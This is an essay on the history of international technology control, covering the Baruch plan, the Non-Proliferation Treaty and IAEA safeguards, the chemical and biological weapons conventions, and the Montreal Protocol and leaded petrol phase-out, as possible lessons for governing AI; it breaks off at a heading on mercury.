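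In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious approach of banning atomic bombs, letting every country build reactors, and sending inspectors to check compliance. Bombs need either plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Power and bomb programmes use the same mines and many of the same plants, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with the product.

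Inspectors would also need to be numerous and very well informed. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant of the type then used to separate uranium-235. Inspectors would have to keep track of individual scientists as well as meters and accounts, which people in any country would resent. Good scientists wouldn't want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith, and inspectors who did no research of their own would fail to recognise new methods.

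The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international body may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine is breaking the rules, whatever the reason. Inspectors then have to find the mine but not prove what it is for, which avoids the problem of low distinguishability.

An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would carry out every "dangerous" activity. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon.

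| Only the Authority | Open to states and companies |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium, meaning raising its share of uranium-235 | Running small research reactors |
| Making and separating plutonium | Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Other nuclear research |

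International control could focus on uranium because it is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and because the consultants believed that rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process.

The Authority would lease fuel to national power stations after denaturing it, which meant mixing in other forms of the same element so that it would still run a reactor but not make a bomb. The consultants thought a state that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. They calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from the dangerous plants that made its fuel. The Authority would therefore have owned about half of all nuclear power.

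The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that no state would have a large advantage if the system broke down. The transition would happen in stages, with the United States sharing scientific knowledge first and the design of the bomb last. The United States could keep making bombs until a later stage that the plan did not specify.

Two of the technical assumptions were wrong. Diluting uranium-235 with ordinary uranium makes it unusable in bombs until someone enriches it again, but nobody has found a practical way to do the same for plutonium. Uranium is also much more widespread than the consultants expected.

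Even so, this restricted the technology itself, and in much more detail than the French plan for airliners. Like that plan, it limited who could own the technology more than how much people could use it. A country that joined would still have had nuclear electricity, but would have had to rely on an international body for its fuel.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it before presenting it. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations and said that no state should be able to veto it. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block any such action. Baruch argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have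 a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate.

Baruch also weakened the Authority's control over mining. Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972) reports that mining executives lobbied him against international ownership, and that a mining engineer on his own team doubted that anyone could manage all the world's sources of uranium. The final proposal gave the Authority "dominion" over uranium, a vaguer term than "ownership", which left room for private and national mines.

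The order of the steps favoured the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that a survey of uranium resources would have come first, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up much. The United States could then have abandoned the process, losing little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism in 1946.

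The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and punish violators under their own laws. The plan kept the veto. He later attacked international ownership as interference in countries' internal affairs and said inspection could not guarantee peace.

Each plan thus required the rival to take the main risk first. If the other side then changed its mind, the rival would get the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. Baruch's demand to remove the veto mattered little by comparison. As Acheson and others observed, if a great power broke the agreement, the others could only threaten war, and they could do that without a vote.

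The Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, the plan went no further. Talks continued without progress until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

### Could the plan have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, conclude that the plan failed for several independent reasons, and that removing any one of them would not have saved it. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe against a larger Soviet army, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Wu reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, guessed in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Two leading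 science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, guessed three or four years, and it took four.

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before anyone had offered him a plan for international control. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on his files to show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with inspectors. He may have done so mainly to look reasonable, since one of his scientific advisers had just warned that the Soviet position appeared to oppose any verification.

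Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The first remark suggests Deadlock, in which Stalin would have refused even mutual restraint. The second fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which he might have accepted a world without bombs but did not believe he could get one. His crash programme to build the bomb is consistent with both, and so is his dislike of foreign inspectors. Even if he wanted a deal, he had reason to fear that inspectors would see how weak his country was after the war.

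States rejected the plan mainly because of the bomb, and civilian benefits had little to do with its failure. Mining companies got the plan changed but did not defeat it, and neither government refused in order to protect nuclear electricity, which did not yet exist. The episode is therefore poor evidence that states reject limits on a technology because it has too many uses.

### Civil help in return for inspection

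In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. He also called for an international agency, which governments founded in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes it as a weaker version of the Authority planned in 1946. The agency inspects plants that belong to others, while the Authority would have owned the dangerous ones itself. By then it was clear that uranium was too common for anyone to control every mine.

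Sharing the technology also spread the means to make bombs. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made the exchange of help for inspection a general rule. It divides its members by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

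| | Nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China | More than 180 states |
| Weapons | May keep them, but must not pass them on | Must not make or acquire them |
| Inspection | Not required | Required for all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Civil nuclear energy | Free to use it | Free to use it, with a promise of help |
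| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith, with no deadline | The same |

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises France as a nuclear-weapon state but not India or Pakistan, although Summerscales writes that it legitimised the weapons programmes of all three. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

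The treaty settled the argument over punishment as Gromyko had wanted. If the agency's governing board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, the board reports that state to the Security Council. The council's five permanent members are also the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, and each can still veto any punishment.

### How inspectors count material

The agency's checks, which it calls safeguards, rely on accounting for nuclear material. The unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium it is 8 kg, compared with the roughly 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb.

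| Material | One significant quantity | The agency aims to detect a loss within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The time limits are shorter for material that a state could turn into a bomb quickly. Suppose each fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) delivered to a power station holds 500 kg of uranium enriched to 4%. Each contains 20 kg of uranium-235, so four assemblies exceed one significant quantity. After use, about 1% of the contents is plutonium, or 5 kg per assembly, so two used assemblies exceed one significant quantity of plutonium. Checking a power station is fairly easy because inspectors can count whole assemblies, read their serial numbers, and install cameras and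 seals.

Plants that handle powders and liquids are harder, because inspectors have to measure the material instead of counting items. They compare what should be there with what they find:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and ends with 515 kg, then 5 kg is unaccounted for. That is less than the 8 kg taken as enough for one bomb, and it may only be measurement error. But at a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the capacity Japan planned for Rokkasho, a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg a year, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore check the inventory more often at such plants and watch the process directly.

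Bookkeeping also misses what a state never declares. Before 1991, Iraq worked on a bomb at secret sites while inspectors regularly checked its declared material. The agency drew up a stronger agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors visit more places, and most states have accepted it.

Even accurate accounting of nuclear material can't stop a determined government from stockpiling it. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites in June 2025. That uranium contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had reported the stockpile as it grew, but they had no power to remove it.

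The 1946 consultants were right that inspection alone gives no guarantee, but they overestimated how many inspectors it would need. The agency now covers almost every country without nuclear weapons with a few hundred inspectors, about as many as the consultants expected a single plant to need. It has much better instruments than they imagined, and it does not have to inspect most of the plants in the countries with the largest weapons programmes.

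### Was it the danger, or the narrowness of the technology?

Some people read this history as proof that states will control even a promising technology if the danger is plain enough. The timing gives that view some support, because states accepted inspection before they knew that nuclear power would disappoint. Makhijani and Saleska calculate that about 45% of the nuclear capacity the United States eventually installed was ordered between 1963 and 1967, just before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The treaty even promises its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which shows that diplomats still took nuclear excavation seriously.

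But the danger was at least as plain in 1946, a few months after Hiroshima, and the plan that would have bound everyone failed. The treaty that succeeded required much less. It left five powers armed, and the other members gave up weapons that most of them had no realistic prospect of building soon. They kept reactors and were promised help with them, so their civilian loss, b in the earlier payoff tables, was close to zero. The danger can explain why they wanted a treaty, but they could accept this one because of its terms.

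States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when many still expected nuclear energy to be widely used, so they cannot have signed because the technology had proved narrow, costly and dependent on rare materials. Those limits better explain why inspection has lasted. If reactors had come to power cars, ships and factories, inspectors would have had to track bomb material through millions of places, and governments would have had far more commercial secrets to protect. Reactors instead stayed in a few hundred large power stations, and Vaynman and Volpe accordingly rate nuclear technology as low in integration.

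Uranium is common, so the point about rare materials needs correcting. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce because making them takes large plants that are hard to build, and governments now watch those plants most closely. The countries that export nuclear equipment have also agreed to restrict its sale, which adds a denial control to the treaty.

The nuclear products that did spread through many sectors are radioactive materials for medicine, industry and research. A scientific panel that the consultants quoted had predicted that such uses would probably matter more than power. These uses involve too little material to make a bomb, so the 1946 plan would have left them open to everyone. The treaty does not restrict them either, so strict international control applies only to nuclear technology with few uses.

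One agreement did make the leading powers give up a civilian use they had hoped to find for nuclear explosives. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as underground ones that spread radioactive debris across borders. It is hard to dig a canal with nuclear explosives without breaking that ban. However, France and China did not join, and the three powers gave up only a speculative method of digging, for which they already had bulldozers and ordinary explosives as alternatives.

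The historical claim therefore holds whether or not nuclear energy counts as general-purpose. It covers only general-purpose technologies, and even if nuclear energy is one, the leading powers never accepted a general limit on it. The treaty's other members accepted only a ban on a particular purpose, though with far more inspection than most such bans.

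## Chemistry and biotechnology: banning a purpose and leaving the technology free

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban those weapons for every member, including the United States, Russia and China, but leave civilian industry free. Biotechnology is on Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list of general-purpose technologies. Industrial chemistry is not on the list, but nearly every other industry uses its products.

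The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their possession. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993 and took effect in 1997.

### How the treaties define a weapon

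A treaty that only listed forbidden substances would not cover poisons invented later. Both conventions instead forbid any toxic chemical or biological agent unless it is for a permitted purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose technologies.

Under the chemical treaty, toxic chemicals are weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, publishes this definition. The biological treaty, quoted by the National Academies, bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes.

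Phosgene shows how the rule works. This gas killed many soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make polyurethane foam and other plastics. A factory can legally make 100 tonnes a day if it pipes all of it into the next stage of production, because the plastics account for the whole amount. If the owner stores 500 tonnes in cylinders and has no customers for it, the quantity no longer fits that purpose. If an army fills shells with phosgene, the gas is a chemical weapon in any amount. The shells are also chemical weapons, even when empty, if their makers designed them specifically to spread poison.

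The chemical treaty also permits research on protection, such as testing gas masks, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as poisonous rocket fuel. Its exception for law enforcement has caused more trouble. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. It took the treaty's members until 2021 to decide that the exception does not cover spraying such drugs.

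When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the treaty's lists of chemicals did not include any Novichok agents. The agent was still illegal as a weapon, and members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

### Turning purposes into tonnages

The general-purpose criterion depends on intention, which inspectors can't see. This was one reason the American consultants of 1946 rejected inspection alone for atomic energy. The chemical treaty addresses this problem with three lists, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and which plants inspectors may visit, but don't limit what is illegal.

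| Chemicals | Example | Declaration required above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin | Almost any amount (each country may hold 1 tonne in all) | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: some industrial use | Thiodiglycol, for inks and mustard gas | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
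| Most unlisted organic chemicals | Solvents | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

Three especially dangerous chemicals in Schedule 2 have lower limits. The treaty also makes allowances for ordinary production. For example, a plant that unavoidably makes a Schedule 1 chemical as a by-product does not count as a weapons factory if the chemical is at most 3% of its output, but the plant must accept inspection.

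The OPCW gives five days' notice before a routine visit to a phosgene plant. Inspectors then have up to a day to compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year, which covers a small share of the several thousand eligible sites. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, but no government has done so.

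The biological treaty has no equivalent system:

| | Chemical treaty | Biological treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Compulsory | Yearly reports, which many members don't submit |
| Routine inspections | Yes | None |
| If one member suspects another | Challenge inspection | Consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council |
| Permanent staff | Several hundred | Four |

Tonnages would be less useful for biology because microbes multiply. With enough food and space, a million bacteria that divide once an hour become about 10¹⁵ in 30 hours, or roughly a kilogram. A government could therefore keep a few vials for vaccine research and produce a stockpile only when it wanted one. Inspectors would have to look at equipment and the pattern of research instead of counting stock.

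### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

Chemical companies advised the negotiators, and several governments ran trial inspections at working plants before the treaty opened for signature. Most companies had little to fear from short visits concerning particular chemicals.

The treaty also allows "managed access", which lets a company protect its secrets during an inspection. The company can cover equipment, turn off computer screens, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Inspectors can set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so a sample does not reveal the company's recipe.

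Companies stood to lose sales if their country stayed outside the treaty. Countries in the treaty may no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, and they need assurances about end use before selling Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries. The main American industry association estimated that its member companies could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if the United States did not join. The association lobbied for the treaty, and the Senate approved it in April 1997, days before it took effect.

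The industry had few secrets, as Vaynman and Volpe emphasise. This probably made inspection easier to accept, but it doesn't explain why companies lobbied for the treaty. The trade penalties explain the lobbying, though they work only once most of the main producers have joined.

### Destruction and later use

A new member has to declare its chemical weapons within 30 days, according to *Information About the Convention*, a guide by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC). It must then destroy them under inspection. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. The United States destroyed the last of this stock in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline.

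Inspectors could confirm the destruction only of what governments had declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had gone on to use sarin and chlorine. The schedules omit chlorine because water companies and factories need so much of it, but the general-purpose criterion makes it illegal as a weapon. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that Syria lost some of its membership rights because of its violations.

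Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack, which Russia denied. Russia had by then finished destroying its declared stock, so either that declaration was incomplete or someone had made more. The treaty has been far better at eliminating large stockpiles than at stopping governments from keeping or making small amounts.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. A former director of the plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, later said it could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in wartime.

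In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but had no right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any complaint to the Security Council. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the weapons programme. The first important defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

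Even without a tip, inspectors might have noticed a programme as large as Biopreparat, but they could easily have missed a much smaller one. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw equipment on a larger scale than they believed civilian research required. However, Pasechnik had already told them where to look.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

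Government experts studied ways to verify compliance with the biological treaty and reported in 1993. The treaty's members set up a negotiating group the next year (CBW Events, 2024). By 2001 the group had a 210-page draft protocol that combined compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol, which more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had backed as a basis for agreement (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*). He said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (Mahley, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva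 Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

Mahley judged verification by whether inspectors would catch a cheat. Supporters of the protocol set a lower standard and wanted governments to be less sure that they could cheat unnoticed. The published version of Mahley's testimony to Congress earlier that month, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), also quotes another witness, Ambassador James Leonard. He accepted that the protocol was imperfect but thought it would still make the United States safer.

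Mahley's concern about secrets had some basis. The United States had the largest biotechnology industry, and a new microbe or production method could be very valuable to a competitor. The country also had secret defence projects. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live agents, to study the threat. Officials considered the project defensive, but its legality was open to dispute. The biological treaty makes an exception for protective work in its ban on agents, but not in its ban on weapons and delivery equipment.

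The talks might have failed even without the American refusal, because the group worked by consensus and some governments were holding out for concessions, including looser export controls.

### The talks in 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) did not formally discuss verification again for about 20 years, according to *Verifying the BWC*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. In 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of its seven topics.

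President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an "AI verification system", as Fluegel (2025) reports. This seemed a large change after two decades of American opposition, but The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) was sceptical. American delegates were still questioning in August 2026 whether any measures should be legally binding, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

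The proposal under discussion, in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), is to set up a further working group, without creating inspections. The new group would study on-site checks, compulsory declarations, investigations of alleged violations and the protection of secrets, and report to a conference due in 2032.

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on about 93.5% of the report's text, some of it only informally. They had also used the structure of the treaty's ban to settle most of the wording on what the further group would discuss. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export controls as one of the most disputed remaining subjects. Some members want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse sales. Every member has to accept the final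 text, and Iran and Russia have raised objections at recent sessions.

The working group's last session opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

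### What states gave up

The leading powers had begun to lose interest in both kinds of weapon before they signed the treaties. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the country's ageing chemical weapons in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making new ones. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter one.

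Governments whose likely targets had no such protection saw more value in gas. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria used it against rebels and civilians. Egypt and North Korea have never joined the chemical weapons treaty, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. The Soviet Union valued biological weapons enough to break the treaty banning them, which it had helped to write.

Low military value helps explain why states signed, but it was not enough to make every signatory comply. Compliance is easier to check when the forbidden purpose leaves traces that civilian work does not. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian uses as hard to tell apart for both technologies, but a large chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material and special munitions, while a biological one can begin with a few vials. With only two treaties to compare, it is hard to separate the effects of inspection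 and military value. Biological weapons have not spread widely, even without inspections. CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit, but governments may have had little use for the weapons.

Purpose bans can therefore bind the leading powers even when the technology is widespread. Members could accept these two bans without giving up much civilian activity because neither treaty limits how many chemical plants or biotechnology laboratories a country may build, or how advanced they may become.

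## Ozone-destroying gases, leaded petrol and mercury: ending products within industries that continue

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons leave civilian factories largely alone. Environmental agreements have interfered much more with ordinary business, ending the manufacture of substances used in refrigerators, cars, electronics and dental fillings. The best known is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has joined. It has stopped nearly all production of the gases that destroy the ozone layer. The leading powers accepted its limits too, so it is a serious test of the idea that states won't give up something their industries depend on.

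### From a safe refrigerant to the ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that don't burn and are barely toxic. Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, helped develop them around 1930 to replace refrigerants such as sulphur dioxide, which could kill people when it leaked. Manufacturers later used CFCs to propel hairspray, expand foam and clean circuit boards. Fire extinguishers used related gases called halons.

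In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland realised that this stability was a danger. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step leaves the chlorine atom free to react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

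The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, when cheap alternatives already existed. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. When 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, an expedition was still gathering the evidence that chlorine was causing the loss.

DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if science showed they were harmful, but it opposed regulation for years. Around 1980 it cut back its research on substitutes, because few customers would buy the more expensive substitutes while CFCs were legal. In 1986 it endorsed an international limit. In early March 1988 it still refused to end production, but it agreed to do so within three weeks, after a scientific panel found that ozone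 was thinning over the northern hemisphere too.

It is hard to say how much of this was self-interest. The economist Scott Barrett points out in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) that the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market when it closed the market for CFCs.

### Cuts, exemptions and money

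The first version of the treaty asked richer countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Governments tightened it twice in five years.

| Agreement | Cuts in CFCs from the 1986 level | Complete end |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989, 20% from 1993, 50% from 1998 | None set |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |

Poorer countries started later and had until 2010 to stop. From 1990 richer countries paid into a fund that covered the extra costs of switching, and by 2009 they had contributed more than $2.5 billion.

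The limits apply to consumption as well as production. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, but since 1993 members have not been allowed to subtract exports to non-members (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). If a member makes 100 tonnes and sells 30 to another member, its consumption is 70. If it sells the 30 to a non-member instead, its consumption is 100, so the exported tonnes count against its limit.

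In 1987 nobody had a replacement for many uses of ozone-destroying gases. A panel that included people from the affected industries reviewed each sector, and governments set new phase-out dates on its advice. Barrett describes a feedback effect in which companies that expected each new alternative to trigger another phase-out had a reason to look for alternatives. Electronics firms had thought CFC-113 would be very hard to replace for cleaning circuit boards. Within a few years they were using water-based cleaners, or solder that left so little residue that they could skip the cleaning.

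Members can allow production to continue for "essential" uses, meaning uses that have no feasible substitute and are either necessary for health or safety or critical to society. Asthma inhalers were the main case, and some still contained CFCs in the 2010s. Farmers obtained similar exemptions for methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil. In 2005, when richer countries were due to give it up, exemptions still allowed American users more than a third of the amount they used in 1991.

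### How the trade ban changed the problem

The treaty bans imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside it. The original text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, also required members to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from the same countries. Negotiators considered a third ban, on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. Experts judged it impracticable, and members never adopted it.

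Barrett argues that these bans turned a collaboration problem, in which each state gains by leaving the sacrifice to others, into a coordination problem. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2019) sets out a general model, and the example here uses simpler numbers. Eleven identical countries make CFCs. Giving them up costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 2 to each of the eleven, itself included. A country that gives them up therefore loses 3 by doing so, whatever the others do. If all eleven give them up, each gains 22 − 5 = 17.

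Now suppose that trade in these goods is worth 1 with each partner, and that members and non-members stop trading with one another.

| Other countries that have joined | Trade if it joins | Trade if it stays out | Gain from joining, no trade ban | Gain from joining, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −3 | −13 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | −3 | −7 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | −3 | −1 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −3 | 7 |

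Once seven other countries have joined, a country benefits from joining too, and each new member increases that benefit for the rest. Below that number, the trade ban discourages joining, because the first countries to join would lose most of their customers. The treaty dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 states, with two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. In laboratory experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups coordinated more reliably when imposing the trade link required enough votes to reach the tipping point. When a single player could impose it, groups tried it more often, but it also failed more often.

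If every other country has joined, a country gains 12 − C by joining too, where C is the cost of giving up the product, so a trade ban can work only if C is below 12. If C is 15, all eleven countries would still be better off with universal restraint (22 − 15 = 7), but each would do better by leaving, even though it would lose its trade. If C is above 22, no country wants the agreement. A cheap substitute keeps C low. A more widely used product might also be worth more in trade, which would make the threat of a ban stronger, but carrying it out would also hurt the members more.

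In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) distinguishes two purposes of trade restrictions: stopping production from moving to countries outside a treaty, and punishing countries for staying out. The threat of punishment has to be believable. In the ozone case it was, because members didn't want to lose their factories to countries outside the treaty and so had their own reason to restrict trade.

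The evidence that the ban worked is indirect. Barrett and Dannenberg cite work by Ulrich Wagner showing that early ratifications caused others to follow. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India resisted at first because it planned to expand its CFC industry, but that the market outside the treaty was shrinking. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, soon after richer countries had created the fund, so it is hard to separate the ban's effect from the fund's. Barrett thinks both were needed, because the fund ensured that poor countries were no worse off for joining and the ban made them worse off if they refused.

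The model also fits some countries better than others. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, even if it acted alone. On those figures, the United States, the world's largest economy, had no incentive to cheat. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* says the reasons ozone was an unusually easy case include benefits large enough to justify unilateral action, available substitutes and scientific consensus.

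### What happened to the ozone layer

Countries have ended more than 99% of the production and consumption of the controlled ozone-destroying substances, according to the UN's weather agency, WMO. According to its 2022 assessment, summarised by AGCanada, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2025 Antarctic hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, and WMO (2026) ranks it among the weakest since 1992. Single years are weak evidence of a trend, however, and NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes this year's greater loss to the weather.

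Members report their own production, and the treaty has no inspectors, but anyone can sample the air for signs of unreported emissions. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, after production should have ended. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had been using it illegally. The authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

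The treaty still allows factories to use ozone-destroying chemicals as raw material for other products. Leaks from this use, together with debris from space, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). People have kept buying refrigerators under the treaty, but some of the replacement chemicals have caused problems too. Hydrofluorocarbons spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members agreed to cut those as well.

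### Leaded petrol

Midgley also discovered, in 1921, that a lead compound stops petrol from igniting too early in an engine. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* reports that five refinery workers died from exposure to the compound in 1924. Even so, almost all petrol contained it by the 1970s. Carmakers then began fitting catalytic converters, which leaded petrol ruins. Refiners could get the same performance without lead by processing the fuel differently or adding other compounds.

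Richer countries acted first on leaded petrol. In 2002 the UN Environment Programme set up a partnership to help the rest. Ipieca, an oil industry association, was a founding member, as it notes in *The global end of leaded petrol* (2021). According to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol less than twenty years before Algeria emptied its last stocks in July 2021.

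No treaty banned leaded petrol. The lead mostly poisoned people near the roads where drivers burned the fuel, so a government that acted alone kept most of the benefit. This is close to what Keohane calls harmony. The main obstacles for poorer countries were a lack of money and technical help. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel, because some of their engines need it to run safely and unleaded replacements have been slow to reach airports.

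### Mercury

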